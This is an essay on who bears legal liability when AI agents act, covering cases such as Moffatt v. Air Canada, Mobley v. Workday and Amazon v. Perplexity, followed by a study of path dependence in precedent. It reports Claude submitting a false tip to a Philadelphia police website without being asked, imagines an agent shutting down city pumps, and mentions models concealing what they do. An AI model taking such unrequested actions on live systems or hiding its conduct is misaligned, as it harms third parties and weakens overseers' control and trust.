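If an AI agent shuts down a city's pumps without being told to, the companies behind it may try to blame the machine. A tribunal in British Columbia considered a similar excuse in a dispute over a plane ticket. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline later refused a refund.

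In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected this because a chatbot is part of the airline's website. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) attributes the quoted phrase to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument.

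Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The case is well known despite the tribunal's low rank. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online, quasi-judicial body for claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind courts. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The airline was therefore directly liable for its own carelessness, so the decision leaves open whether a careful company would have to pay for a chatbot's mistake.

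The chatbot in Moffatt only answered a question, but in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

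Anthropic had both trained the model and run it, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. There was therefore no second company to argue with over responsibility, and the tip was either Anthropic's act or nobody's. On Rivers's reasoning, Anthropic could not blame Claude. But Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and lost money, while nobody seems to have relied on the tip.

### What lawyers mean by an agent

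Engineers call software an agent when it takes actions. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. American courts often take their definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, divides that definition into four elements: the principal agrees to the arrangement, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the agent is subject to the principal's control, and the agent agrees to the arrangement, even if only by doing the work.

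An agent with authority can commit the principal to a contract. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has allowed, because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a restaurant owner privately tells the manager to spend no more than $500 on any order. A supplier who has dealt with the manager for years and doesn't know about the limit can probably still hold the owner to the manager's $600 order.

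For wrongful acts, the main test is scope of employment. An employer is liable if an employee causes harm while doing assigned work, even if the employee does it badly or against instructions. The employer usually isn't liable if the employee was acting for their own purposes, such as using the delivery van to rob a bank. A company also generally isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, whose methods it does not control.

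All of this assumes that the agent is a person, either a human being or an organisation that the law treats as one. An agent must consent to the job, owes the principal loyalty, and can be sued for its own wrongs. The Restatement's commentary says a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

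Claude was therefore not Anthropic's agent in the legal sense when it sent the tip, and it had no authority that it could have exceeded. Calling Claude an instrument does not by itself make Anthropic liable, because mostly the ordinary rules of liability then apply. If a factory's lathe throws a bolt at a visitor, the visitor normally has to show that somebody was careless or that a rule of strict liability applies before the factory has to pay.

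### The vendor as the employers' agent

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, although the software itself cannot. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over forty, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened candidates through Workday's platform. He received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate, and it defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

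Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that it had relied on treating Workday as an employment agency. That July, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had handed over their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview, and that the software did more than apply their criteria by rote. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

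Agency law usually makes a principal liable for what its agent does. In Mobley's suit, it instead brings the agent itself under a statute written for employers. That agent is Workday, not its algorithm. Lin remarked that nothing in the discrimination statutes distinguishes between delegating a task to an automated agent and delegating it to a live one, but she didn't need to find that the software was a legal person.

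The difficult element is control. An employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate, so it is odd to say that Workday works under the employer's control. Chang replies that the law requires only a right to control, which the employer keeps if it can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. That seems right for an agent in the broad sense, but the test is easy to meet, since almost any customer can cancel a contract. The theory must therefore be limited by how much of the decision the vendor has taken over. Chang would exclude a vendor that supplies a searchable database without scoring anyone.

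An appeals court could still overturn the ruling. Workday relies on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision, *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, which held that supervisors are not personally liable under the main federal law on employment discrimination. Lin thought *Miller* was meant to spare individuals with limited resources and did not protect a corporation. Workday has also attacked another of her rulings, on age discrimination, because it relied on a precedent that deferred to a federal agency's views, and the Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024. Chang argues that the agency theory would survive a similar attack because "agent" in the statute takes its meaning from the common law, not from the federal agency's guidance.

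In May 2025 Lin let applicants nationwide join the age discrimination claim in Mobley's case, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that Workday has had to produce its customer list. According to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026), Lin rejected most of Workday's objections to the newest version of the complaint in June 2026. Lin indicated that California's discrimination laws may protect applicants elsewhere if the conduct originated from Workday's California operations. No court has yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated.

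This reasoning is little help with the Philadelphia tip, because no customer had delegated anything to Anthropic. It would also fit poorly if a customer had been running Claude, because hardly any customer would have asked a model to report a murder, whereas an employer that buys screening software does want it to reject applicants.

### Who entered Amazon's store?

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on a user's behalf. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity released the browser anyway and declined to label the Assistant's visits, which would have let Amazon recognise and block them. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally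 accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop entering Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that it was doing so "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit lifted her order on 4 August. That made it the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the hacking statute, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

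When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the user's browser carries them out. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, on the evidence before the appeals court, Perplexity therefore never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

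The court also held that the Assistant could not be the one that gained access because, "however advanced", it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This reasoning is convincing, but a court still has to decide who was using the tool. The software on Perplexity's servers chose each step, so the company and the user were arguably using it together. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting the result, notes that the court did not think sending instructions gave Perplexity enough control.

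The court ruled this way partly because the hacking statute is a criminal law, and courts resolve real doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges feared Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who used an AI browser. Claims for compensation after an accident raise no such fear, which is a good reason not to apply the ruling to them. The court itself refused to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims".

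Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* connects the decision with the volitional conduct rule in copyright, which Perplexity also relies on against the newspapers. Goldman comments beneath McCarthy's post that the opinion gives courts reason to examine what an agent's provider does for its users, and that a provider that crosses some "currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor. According to Cooley, the result might differ if an agent communicated more directly with a website's servers or acted more autonomously. A shopping agent that runs in the provider's data centre while its user is asleep would do both.

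Perplexity's win on this point may leave users worse off. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that those terms address customers who deploy an agent, not the company that made it. Amazon could in theory sue its own shoppers, though it has obvious reasons not to.

In August, Amazon asked for a rehearing and warned of "rogue actions" by agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed a new complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026),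 Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, and now relies more on contract law. Because the ruling depended on what those servers did, new evidence about them could change the outcome without any change in the law.

The reasoning is also harder to apply when the user did not ask for the act. The Ninth Circuit was considering customers who sent the Assistant to do specific things. If somebody at Anthropic started the session in which Claude sent the tip, calling Claude a tool would attribute the act to that person or the company, but neither intended Claude to contact the police. An anti-hacking claim would probably fail in any case, because a public tip form is open to everyone.

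### Contracts that no human read

Automated decisions came up in contract law earlier than in most other fields, because companies were trading through computers long before chatbots existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

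The term "electronic agent" is misleading, since the drafters' commentary describes such an agent as a tool of the person who employs it. This can leave the user worse off than a principal who acts through a human agent. Suppose a dentist asks a shopping agent to buy a box of gloves, and it orders four hundred. If a human assistant had done this, the dentist could say that the assistant had no authority, and the supplier would have to show that it reasonably believed otherwise. If the shopping agent is only a tool, the order is the dentist's own, much as if the dentist had mistyped the quantity. The dentist would need some other defence, such as a mistake that the supplier should have noticed.

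Section 14 provides only that a contract *may* be formed, though, and leaves its terms to the rest of contract law, so it does not establish that the dentist is bound. The federal E-Sign Act is more explicit about this gap. It protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", without specifying when an action is attributable. The 1999 commentary also describes future programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, with the expectation that courts would adapt the definition to them.

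*Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, is about what a computer's owner knows when the computer makes a deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault on its side cut off its market price data, and the exchange began selling the holdings of some customers who had borrowed to trade. B2C2's trading program took the other side of these trades, selling the customers about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

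Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. No human at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. By four to one, it considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran out. The majority found that he had not foreseen that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, or tried to exploit such a mistake, so it upheld the contracts.

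That works for a program that always does what somebody wrote, as the trial judge had stressed this one did. A language model has no single programmer, and the people who train it do not write rules for particular situations. If a court applied the majority's test to the Philadelphia tip, it would ask what people at Anthropic knew when they built and deployed the model. Laws against false police reports generally require the person reporting to know that the report is false, and on the known facts, nobody at Anthropic knew that there was a report.

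Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Anyone would have realised that something had gone badly wrong. His test doesn't depend on what a programmer knew and would be easier to apply to a model, but it treats a company as knowing something that none of its people knew.

### The excuse that California abolished

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

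The statute does not make any of them liable. The plaintiff must still prove every part of a claim, such as a duty of care and a breach of it. The statute expressly lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the utility company and the developer of its agent blame each other for the pumps, the statute doesn't determine who is at fault.

A defendant barred from arguing that the agent shut down the pumps by itself can also make much of the same argument by saying that no reasonable company would have foreseen the shutdown. The facts would be much the same, and a jury might find the second version just as persuasive. But foreseeability can be tested against evidence. If the developer's own engineers had seen the agent exceed its instructions in trials, the developer would struggle to claim surprise, whereas a bare defence of autonomy could have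 made the engineers' knowledge irrelevant.

In a California suit over the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic could not argue in its defense that Claude had acted alone. It could still argue that the tip was unforeseeable or that it harmed nobody, and the second argument would probably be enough. The ban on the acted-alone defense matters more in a case like the pumps, because it prevents a court from tracing responsibility back to the AI and no further. The ban applies only where California law does.

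### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, but if a company replaces its staff with AI, there may be nobody whose state of mind a court can examine. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin focus on this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They think AI programs, at least those that existed then, do not have intentions as people do. If liability requires intention, someone might avoid it by using such a program.

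Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which the law already uses where evidence of what people were thinking is unreliable or unavailable. One kind treats an actor as intending the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another ignores intention and requires reasonable care. They would apply these standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI, because the program cannot pay or be punished. They compare these people and companies to principals who employ agents for risky work. Their guiding principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

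Under this approach, liability for the Philadelphia tip would depend on whether a reasonable company would have let the model submit forms on live websites and how soon it should have noticed, not on whether Claude or an Anthropic employee had a guilty mind. A court can answer those questions with ordinary evidence, such as logs and other developers' practices.

This approach depends little on whether Ayres and Balkin are right about intentions. Newer models make plans and sometimes conceal what they are doing. Philosophers can disagree about whether that amounts to intending something, but a court that asks only about reasonable care does not have to settle the question.

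The approach has a drawback, because some rules deliberately require intention or knowledge. The actual malice rule protects people who criticise public figures, and the US Supreme Court derived it from the Constitution, so lower courts cannot replace it with a reasonableness standard just because a chatbot wrote the statement. Similarly, in criminal law, few people would want a prosecutor to convict an engineer of making a false report just because a model's behaviour was foreseeable. Ayres and Balkin's standards are easier to accept when the only question is who should compensate a victim.

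### Should companies answer for AI as they do for employees?

The principle that AI should not lower a company's duties can also support liability without fault, which is stricter than a duty of care. Suppose a nurse carelessly gives a patient ten times the correct dose. The hospital is liable even if it chose, trained and supervised the nurse perfectly. If software makes the same mistake, there is no careless employee, and the UK taskforce's view is that nobody can be vicariously liable for the software. The patient has to prove that the hospital or the developer was itself careless, so the hospital gains a defence by replacing the nurse with software.

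Vicarious liability for AI would remove that advantage. The patient would not have to find an error in the model's development, and the cost would fall on a company that profits from the system and can insure against its mistakes. Schneier and Sanders support such a rule. They argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way, because companies would otherwise have a reason to replace people with less reliable machines. They would accept it if the rule made some AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable. They say little about people who cannot afford a human lawyer and might prefer a fallible AI one to none.

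If a court treated an AI agent as if it were an employee, it would need a standard for the AI's conduct, because an employer is liable for what an employee does only if the employee has done something wrong. For tasks that people also perform, the court could ask what a careful person, such as a nurse, would have done. That comparison fails when an AI reads ten thousand scans an hour, because no person can do that. If the court asked instead what a good AI system would have done, it would be examining the system's design, and the case would look a lot like one about a defective product.

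Treating an AI agent like an employee also requires deciding who its employer is. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts ask which firm controlled the work at the time. The developer of a rented model has shaped its general behaviour, while the deployer gives it instructions and access to particular systems. Schneier and Sanders choose the deployer, which victims can usually identify and which decided to use AI for the job. But a small clinic that rents a model can't retrain it, and the developer may be the only company able to prevent another accident. The clinic could ask the developer to share the risk by contract, as Fellows advises employers to do with vendors of hiring software, but a large developer may refuse.

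Scope of employment is the hardest test to apply when an AI agent does something unexpected. If a human tester at Anthropic had sent a false tip to the police, a court would ask whether the tester was doing the job badly or pursuing some private purpose. Claude has no employment outside the task and no private purpose that a court would recognise. A court could therefore treat everything Claude does during a task as within scope, which would come close to strict liability. Or it could rule that the tip was outside the scope because nobody had assigned Claude to contact the police. The company would then escape liability when its agent acted on its own, and the victims of the pumps would lose.

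The argument from substitution is strong where AI takes over a job that a person used to do, because courts can still apply the old standard of care and the victim should not be worse off. It is weaker for new activities, where "vicarious liability" would be another name for strict liability, and it would be more honest to debate strict liability directly. Ramakrishnan's proposal would let victims take a negligence claim to a jury when a model behaves as a human wrongdoer would. This would fill much of the same gap without treating the AI as an employee, so courts may find it easier to adopt.

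### Delaware's company without people

Another option is to create a new kind of legal person. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal. The proposal is not yet law. Existing Delaware law requires corporate directors to be human, so a firm run entirely by AI cannot have a lawful board there.

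An AIC would appeal to victims because it could own property, buy insurance and be a defendant. It could also be a principal or an agent. If an AIC had been running Claude when it sent the Philadelphia tip, the police would have had an obvious party to complain to, and the AIC could not have said that nobody acted.

But an ordinary corporation also shields its owners, who normally lose no more than they invested. If an AIC gives its founders the same protection, they could set one up with $10,000 and let it run an AI agent that controls a city's water pumps. If the agent poisoned the water or cut it off, the residents could claim only against the $10,000. Courts sometimes make the owners of undercapitalised companies pay when they have abused the corporate form. But courts usually look for misconduct by the owners, and the founders of an autonomous firm could truthfully say that they had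 no part in its decisions. Compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement would help, if the legislature set the amount with large accidents in mind.

Personhood might also weaken the incentive to be careful. Fines and lawsuits deter companies largely because the people in them fear losing money, their jobs or their freedom, and an AIC may have no such people. The European Parliament raised a similar idea in 2017, when it suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields opposed the idea in an open letter, and the European Commission did not pursue it.

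Delaware's choice would have effects well beyond the state. Claims Journal notes that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, and other states generally respect the limited liability of companies formed in Delaware. A victim in Ohio could therefore be left suing an AIC with no money. The victim might still have a claim against the developer for its own carelessness in supplying the model, unless the statute creating AICs also ruled that out.

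## How does one ruling shape the next?

Courts have given different answers about who acts when someone uses an AI system. The answer was the user in Quizlet's case and in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, and the company in the two Munich cases. Most judges who face the question next will be free to choose among these answers. A few early rulings could settle the question for decades if those judges adopt whichever answer is most common, but the rulings will matter much less if the judges reason through it themselves.

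### Three kinds of path dependence

In *Path Dependence in the Law*, the law professor Hathaway describes three kinds of path dependence, drawn from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

Under increasing returns, a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. Railways are the usual example. *Path Dependence* explains that new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when engineers preferred another width. Hathaway thinks courts behave similarly, because each decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form. When Judge Hsu ruled for Quizlet, he could cite thirty years of decisions about machines and their users. A ruling that Quizlet was the copier would have required much more explanation.

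Evolutionary path dependence means the law stays much the same for long periods and then changes abruptly, but only by reworking what it already contains. In Cox, the Supreme Court removed one basis for contributory liability in a single decision. It left two others, and one of these, inducement, came from the Court's earlier decision about Grokster's file-sharing software.

With sequencing, the result depends on the order in which the options come up, even if no judge ever has a change of mind. Suppose three appeal judges rank the candidates for "who acts" like this:

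| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | User | Deployer | Developer |
| Judge B | Deployer | Developer | User |
| Judge C | Developer | User | Deployer |

If the first case is about whether the user or the deployer acted, judges A and C outvote B and choose the user. When a later case sets the user against the developer, B and C choose the developer, and that becomes the rule. But if the first case had set the deployer against the developer, A and B would have chosen the deployer, and in a later case between the deployer and the user, A and C would have chosen the user. Precedent causes the difference because it stops the judges from going back to a candidate they have rejected. The order of cases matters only if no candidate would beat each of the others in a straight vote, which requires the judges to be divided in a particular way.

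### A model with numbers

A simple model shows how strong increasing returns could be. Suppose one court has ruled that the user acts and another that the developer acts, and each new court follows an existing ruling picked at random. The third court is equally likely to go either way. If it rules that the user acts, so have two of the three courts, and the chance that the fourth court agrees is 2/3. If there had been ten rulings on each side, the same extra ruling would have raised that chance only to 11/21, or about 52%.

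Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The mix of rulings eventually settles at a level determined by luck. If the first two rulings split, every final mix is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one side ends up with more than four-fifths of the rulings. If the first twenty split evenly, that chance is about 0.3%.

Judges consider the merits as well as earlier rulings. Suppose the merits always support treating the developer as the one who acts, and each court decides on the merits with probability *q* and otherwise follows a past ruling picked at random. If a share *x* of past rulings name the user instead, the next one will do so with probability (1 − *q*)*x*. The rulings then converge on the merits if *q* is above zero, but this can take a very long time, because after *n* rulings the next one multiplies the user's expected share by 1 − *q*/(*n* + 1), which is close to 1 when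 *n* is large.

With *q* = 0.2, multiplying these factors from the third ruling to the hundredth gives about 0.47, so nearly half the initial bias remains after 100 rulings. The user's share, which should be zero, starts at 50% and still averages about 24% after 100 rulings and about 15% after 1,000.

Hathaway suggests that courts consider relaxing precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. In the model, this would mean a higher *q*. If half of all courts decided on the merits, the user's share at 100 rulings would be about 7.5% instead of 24%.

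But a higher *q* has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, points out that precedent restrains judges with idiosyncratic preferences and lets people predict the legal consequences of what they do. A deployer deciding whether to buy insurance may prefer a mediocre rule it can rely on to a better one that the next judge might abandon. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, goes further and argues that slow development from precedent allows a society to improve its laws sustainably. This argument defends path dependence in general, and it is less persuasive for a rule that courts adopted before they understood the technology.

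The model leaves out appeals, the hierarchy of courts, and statutes. An appeal court can reverse a ruling, which removes it from the urn. A ruling by a state's highest court binds every court below it, which is like adding thousands of rulings at once. A legislature can pass a statute that overrides all the earlier rulings. Higher courts can therefore correct an early mistake much faster than the model suggests, or make it binding across a whole state. The model also assumes that judges see a later case as the same kind of case, but Judge Adams did not apply Walters in Starbuck's case because the circumstances differed.

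Judges seem to break with precedent less often than they once did. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,976,542 American opinions from 1800 to 2000 in *When Common Law Ages*. For each, they counted the later opinions that cited it without citing the precedents it relied on, subtracted those that cited both, and divided by the number of relevant later cases. A score near 1 means later judges treated the opinion as a new starting point. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which struck down racial segregation in public schools in 1954, scores 0.33, while most decisions of that period score around 0.1. The average score fell sharply in the nineteenth century and more slowly in the twentieth.

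Lee and colleagues suspect that judges have too much case law to reconsider, since the number of published cases has grown much faster than the population. They also blame political polarisation among judges. The main exceptions are the US Supreme Court, which had several disruptive periods in the late twentieth century, and the federal courts after the Civil War. They think inventions such as the telephone probably contributed to the disruption after the Civil War, which gives some reason to hope that AI will also lead judges to reconsider earlier rulings. But citations show only whether judges build on earlier cases, not whether those cases were right. The trend is therefore good evidence of path dependence but little evidence for or against lock-in, which requires that a better rule was available.

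### When the first case is a strange one

An early ruling does more damage if it comes from an unusual case. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, thinks the common law may be weaker because judges make rules while looking at a real dispute, a feature lawyers often praise. A judge who makes a rule has to imagine all the future cases it will cover, and the case in the courtroom is so vivid that it can easily seem typical of the rest. He compares this with people who buy insurance a week after a hurricane and overestimate the chance of another one. Even a judge who knows that the case is unusual may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The judge also has to do justice to the people in court, and may choose whichever rule gives them the right result.

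Schauer's main example is New York Times v. Sullivan. The Supreme Court had almost no experience with defamation when it created the actual malice rule. The plaintiff was a powerful official in Alabama, the jury wanted to punish northern agitators, and huge awards threatened the civil rights movement. Schauer does not claim that the rule is wrong, but he doubts that the same justices would have adopted it without those facts. Forty years later, no other country had adopted it. Because of Sullivan, Robby Starbuck now has to prove what people at Google knew about the output of a language model.

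The early AI cases also have unusual facts. The only person who read the accusation against Walters soon knew it was false, and the disputed text in Quizlet apparently all came from users' uploads. A judge who drew a general rule about chatbots from either case would probably be generalising from an atypical reader or source of text.

Most of Schauer's evidence comes from experiments on individual judgment rather than measurements of legal rules. But appeals judges sit in panels and hear from lawyers who are paid to point out how a rule could go wrong in other cases. Schauer accepts that a court can protect itself by making a narrower rule or stressing how unusual the facts are. *Judges as Rulemakers*, an essay in reply, finds his account of the risks very persuasive but his overall verdict on the common law perhaps too severe.

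### Disputes that never become precedents

In the urn model, every dispute adds a ruling. In practice, the parties can settle, and one of them may care much more than the other about the precedent a ruling would set. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divides litigants into "one-shotters", such as someone injured in a car accident, and "repeat players", such as the insurance company on the other side. A one-shotter wants the best result in the current case, while a repeat player can "play for rules" by settling cases that might produce a bad precedent and fighting those that might produce a good one.

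Suppose a developer faces 50 similar suits, and each would normally settle for $1 million. An appeal court is about to hear one of them, and a ruling that the developer acts would raise the cost of settling the other 49 by half, or $24.5 million in total. The developer would therefore be willing to pay this one plaintiff several times what the claim is worth to settle before the ruling. The plaintiff would probably accept, because they gain nothing from a precedent that helps the other plaintiffs.

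Galanter gives an example from disputes between American carmakers and their dealers. The carmakers wanted guidelines for the future, so they could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. The US government is also selective about its cases. It took only about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

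Galanter admits that this strategy has limits. A company cannot fight every case, only a small fraction of lawsuits involve a disagreement about the rules, and an in-house lawyer may prefer whatever is safest for their own career. A settlement can also work somewhat like a precedent if the claimants' lawyers tell each other what they got.

The imbalance also varies between the AI cases. In the copyright cases, newspapers, record companies and royalty societies are also repeat players and have strong reasons to want a ruling. The families suing over chatbots are one-shotters, although some of their lawyers, such as Tech Justice Law, are repeat players. But a lawyer who wants a precedent must still let the client accept a good settlement offer, and Garcia's case settled.

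Even if neither side acts strategically, the disputes that reach judgment are not a representative sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in a 1984 model, which Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* describes and tests against later research. In the model, each side estimates, with some error, how the facts compare with the legal standard. The case goes to trial if the two sides disagree about the plaintiff's chances by more than the extra cost of a trial divided by the damages at stake.

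Suppose a plaintiff claims $1 million, and a trial would cost the two sides together $200,000 more than a settlement. If the facts look borderline to the plaintiff, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and expects $500,000. A defendant whose estimate of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to itself sees a 16% chance of losing and expects to pay $160,000. The $340,000 gap is larger than the $200,000 they would save by settling, so they cannot agree on a settlement. Now suppose the claim looks weak to both sides, but their estimates of the facts are just as far apart. The plaintiff might see a 2.2% chance of winning and the defendant a 0.1% chance of losing. The gap is then about $21,000, and they settle. Close cases are therefore more likely than clear ones to reach a judge.

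Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Most studies have not found this, but Klerman and Lee report strong support for the more basic point that tried cases are not a random sample. In one study, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Defendants seem to have settled the strong claims and fought the weak ones.

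If AI companies settle strong claims and fight weak ones, much of the early law will come from weak claims. Walters's suit against OpenAI looks like an example, since he admitted that he had lost nothing. A developer could win favourable precedents against plaintiffs who would have lost under almost any rule, then cite them against a plaintiff with a good case. But the cases that go to trial are not always the weaker ones. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, juries found guilt in 82% of the cases that the parties fought and only 37% of those they had tried to settle. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found hardly any difference between trials and settlements.

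Fewer cases settle than lawyers often assume. Priest and Klein put the American settlement rate at 99%, because only about 1% of cases went to trial. Klerman and Lee consider two-thirds a better estimate, since judges end many cases on motions. Quizlet and Walters both ended on motions, at least at first instance, and either could then have been appealed.

### How much depends on the rule

Some precedents are easy to drop because little else relies on them. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, argues that the scope for changing a rule depends on how "embedded" it is, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. A rule is especially hard to remove when the organisation of the legal system also supports it.

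By this measure, most of the new AI rulings should be easy to change. If Florida's courts decided next year that a chatbot app is never a product, the decision would disrupt a few pending suits and perhaps some insurance policies. In ten years, the same decision might disrupt thousands of contracts that divide the risk between developers and deployers.

Unlike other early AI rulings, one that applies an older doctrine to AI can be hard to reverse from its first day, because companies already rely on that doctrine. Copyright's volitional conduct requirement, for example, already protects companies that run web forums and recording services. A judge who wanted to abandon it for chatbots would have to explain why chatbots are different or else put those companies at risk too. This reliance may matter more than how early the ruling came, and it makes lock-in more likely in copyright than in the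 newer disputes over chatbots and products liability.

### Does the common law correct itself?

Many economists have been more optimistic about judge-made law, arguing that it drifts towards efficient rules, roughly those that keep the total cost of accidents, precautions and disputes low. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) summarises their theories before testing them. Posner had argued in 1973 that judges have personal and career reasons to prefer efficient rules. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each offered an argument that does not depend on what judges want. Inefficient rules cause more losses, so people challenge them more often, which makes those rules less likely to survive.

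The argument works even if judges decide at random. Suppose litigants challenge a bad rule three times a decade and a good one once a decade, and each challenge has an even chance of producing either rule. The good rule will then be in force three-quarters of the time, because courts replace the bad one sooner.

In 2007, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer described another mechanism, in which judges pull the law toward their own differing preferences but usually distinguish an earlier case instead of overruling it. A judge distinguishes a case by saying that it does not apply because some fact is different. The old ruling still applies to its own facts, and the new one adds information that makes the law more precise. The law improves on average, although it may never become fully efficient. For instance, a court could keep Quizlet's rule for text that users upload and hold the developer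 responsible for text that the model memorised.

Gennaioli and Shleifer's mechanism works only if judges' views differ, since biases that all point the same way will not cancel out. Priest and Rubin's works only if people keep suing. A bad rule about false accusations by chatbots would produce plenty of plaintiffs, but a bad rule about mass poisoning would produce none until the first poisoning. And if the people who bear the losses are one-shotters, who rarely go to court, the company that benefits from the rule can pay them to settle. *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* attributes the efficiency of the older common law partly to weak precedent and competition between courts, and argues that institutional changes have since made the common law less efficient.

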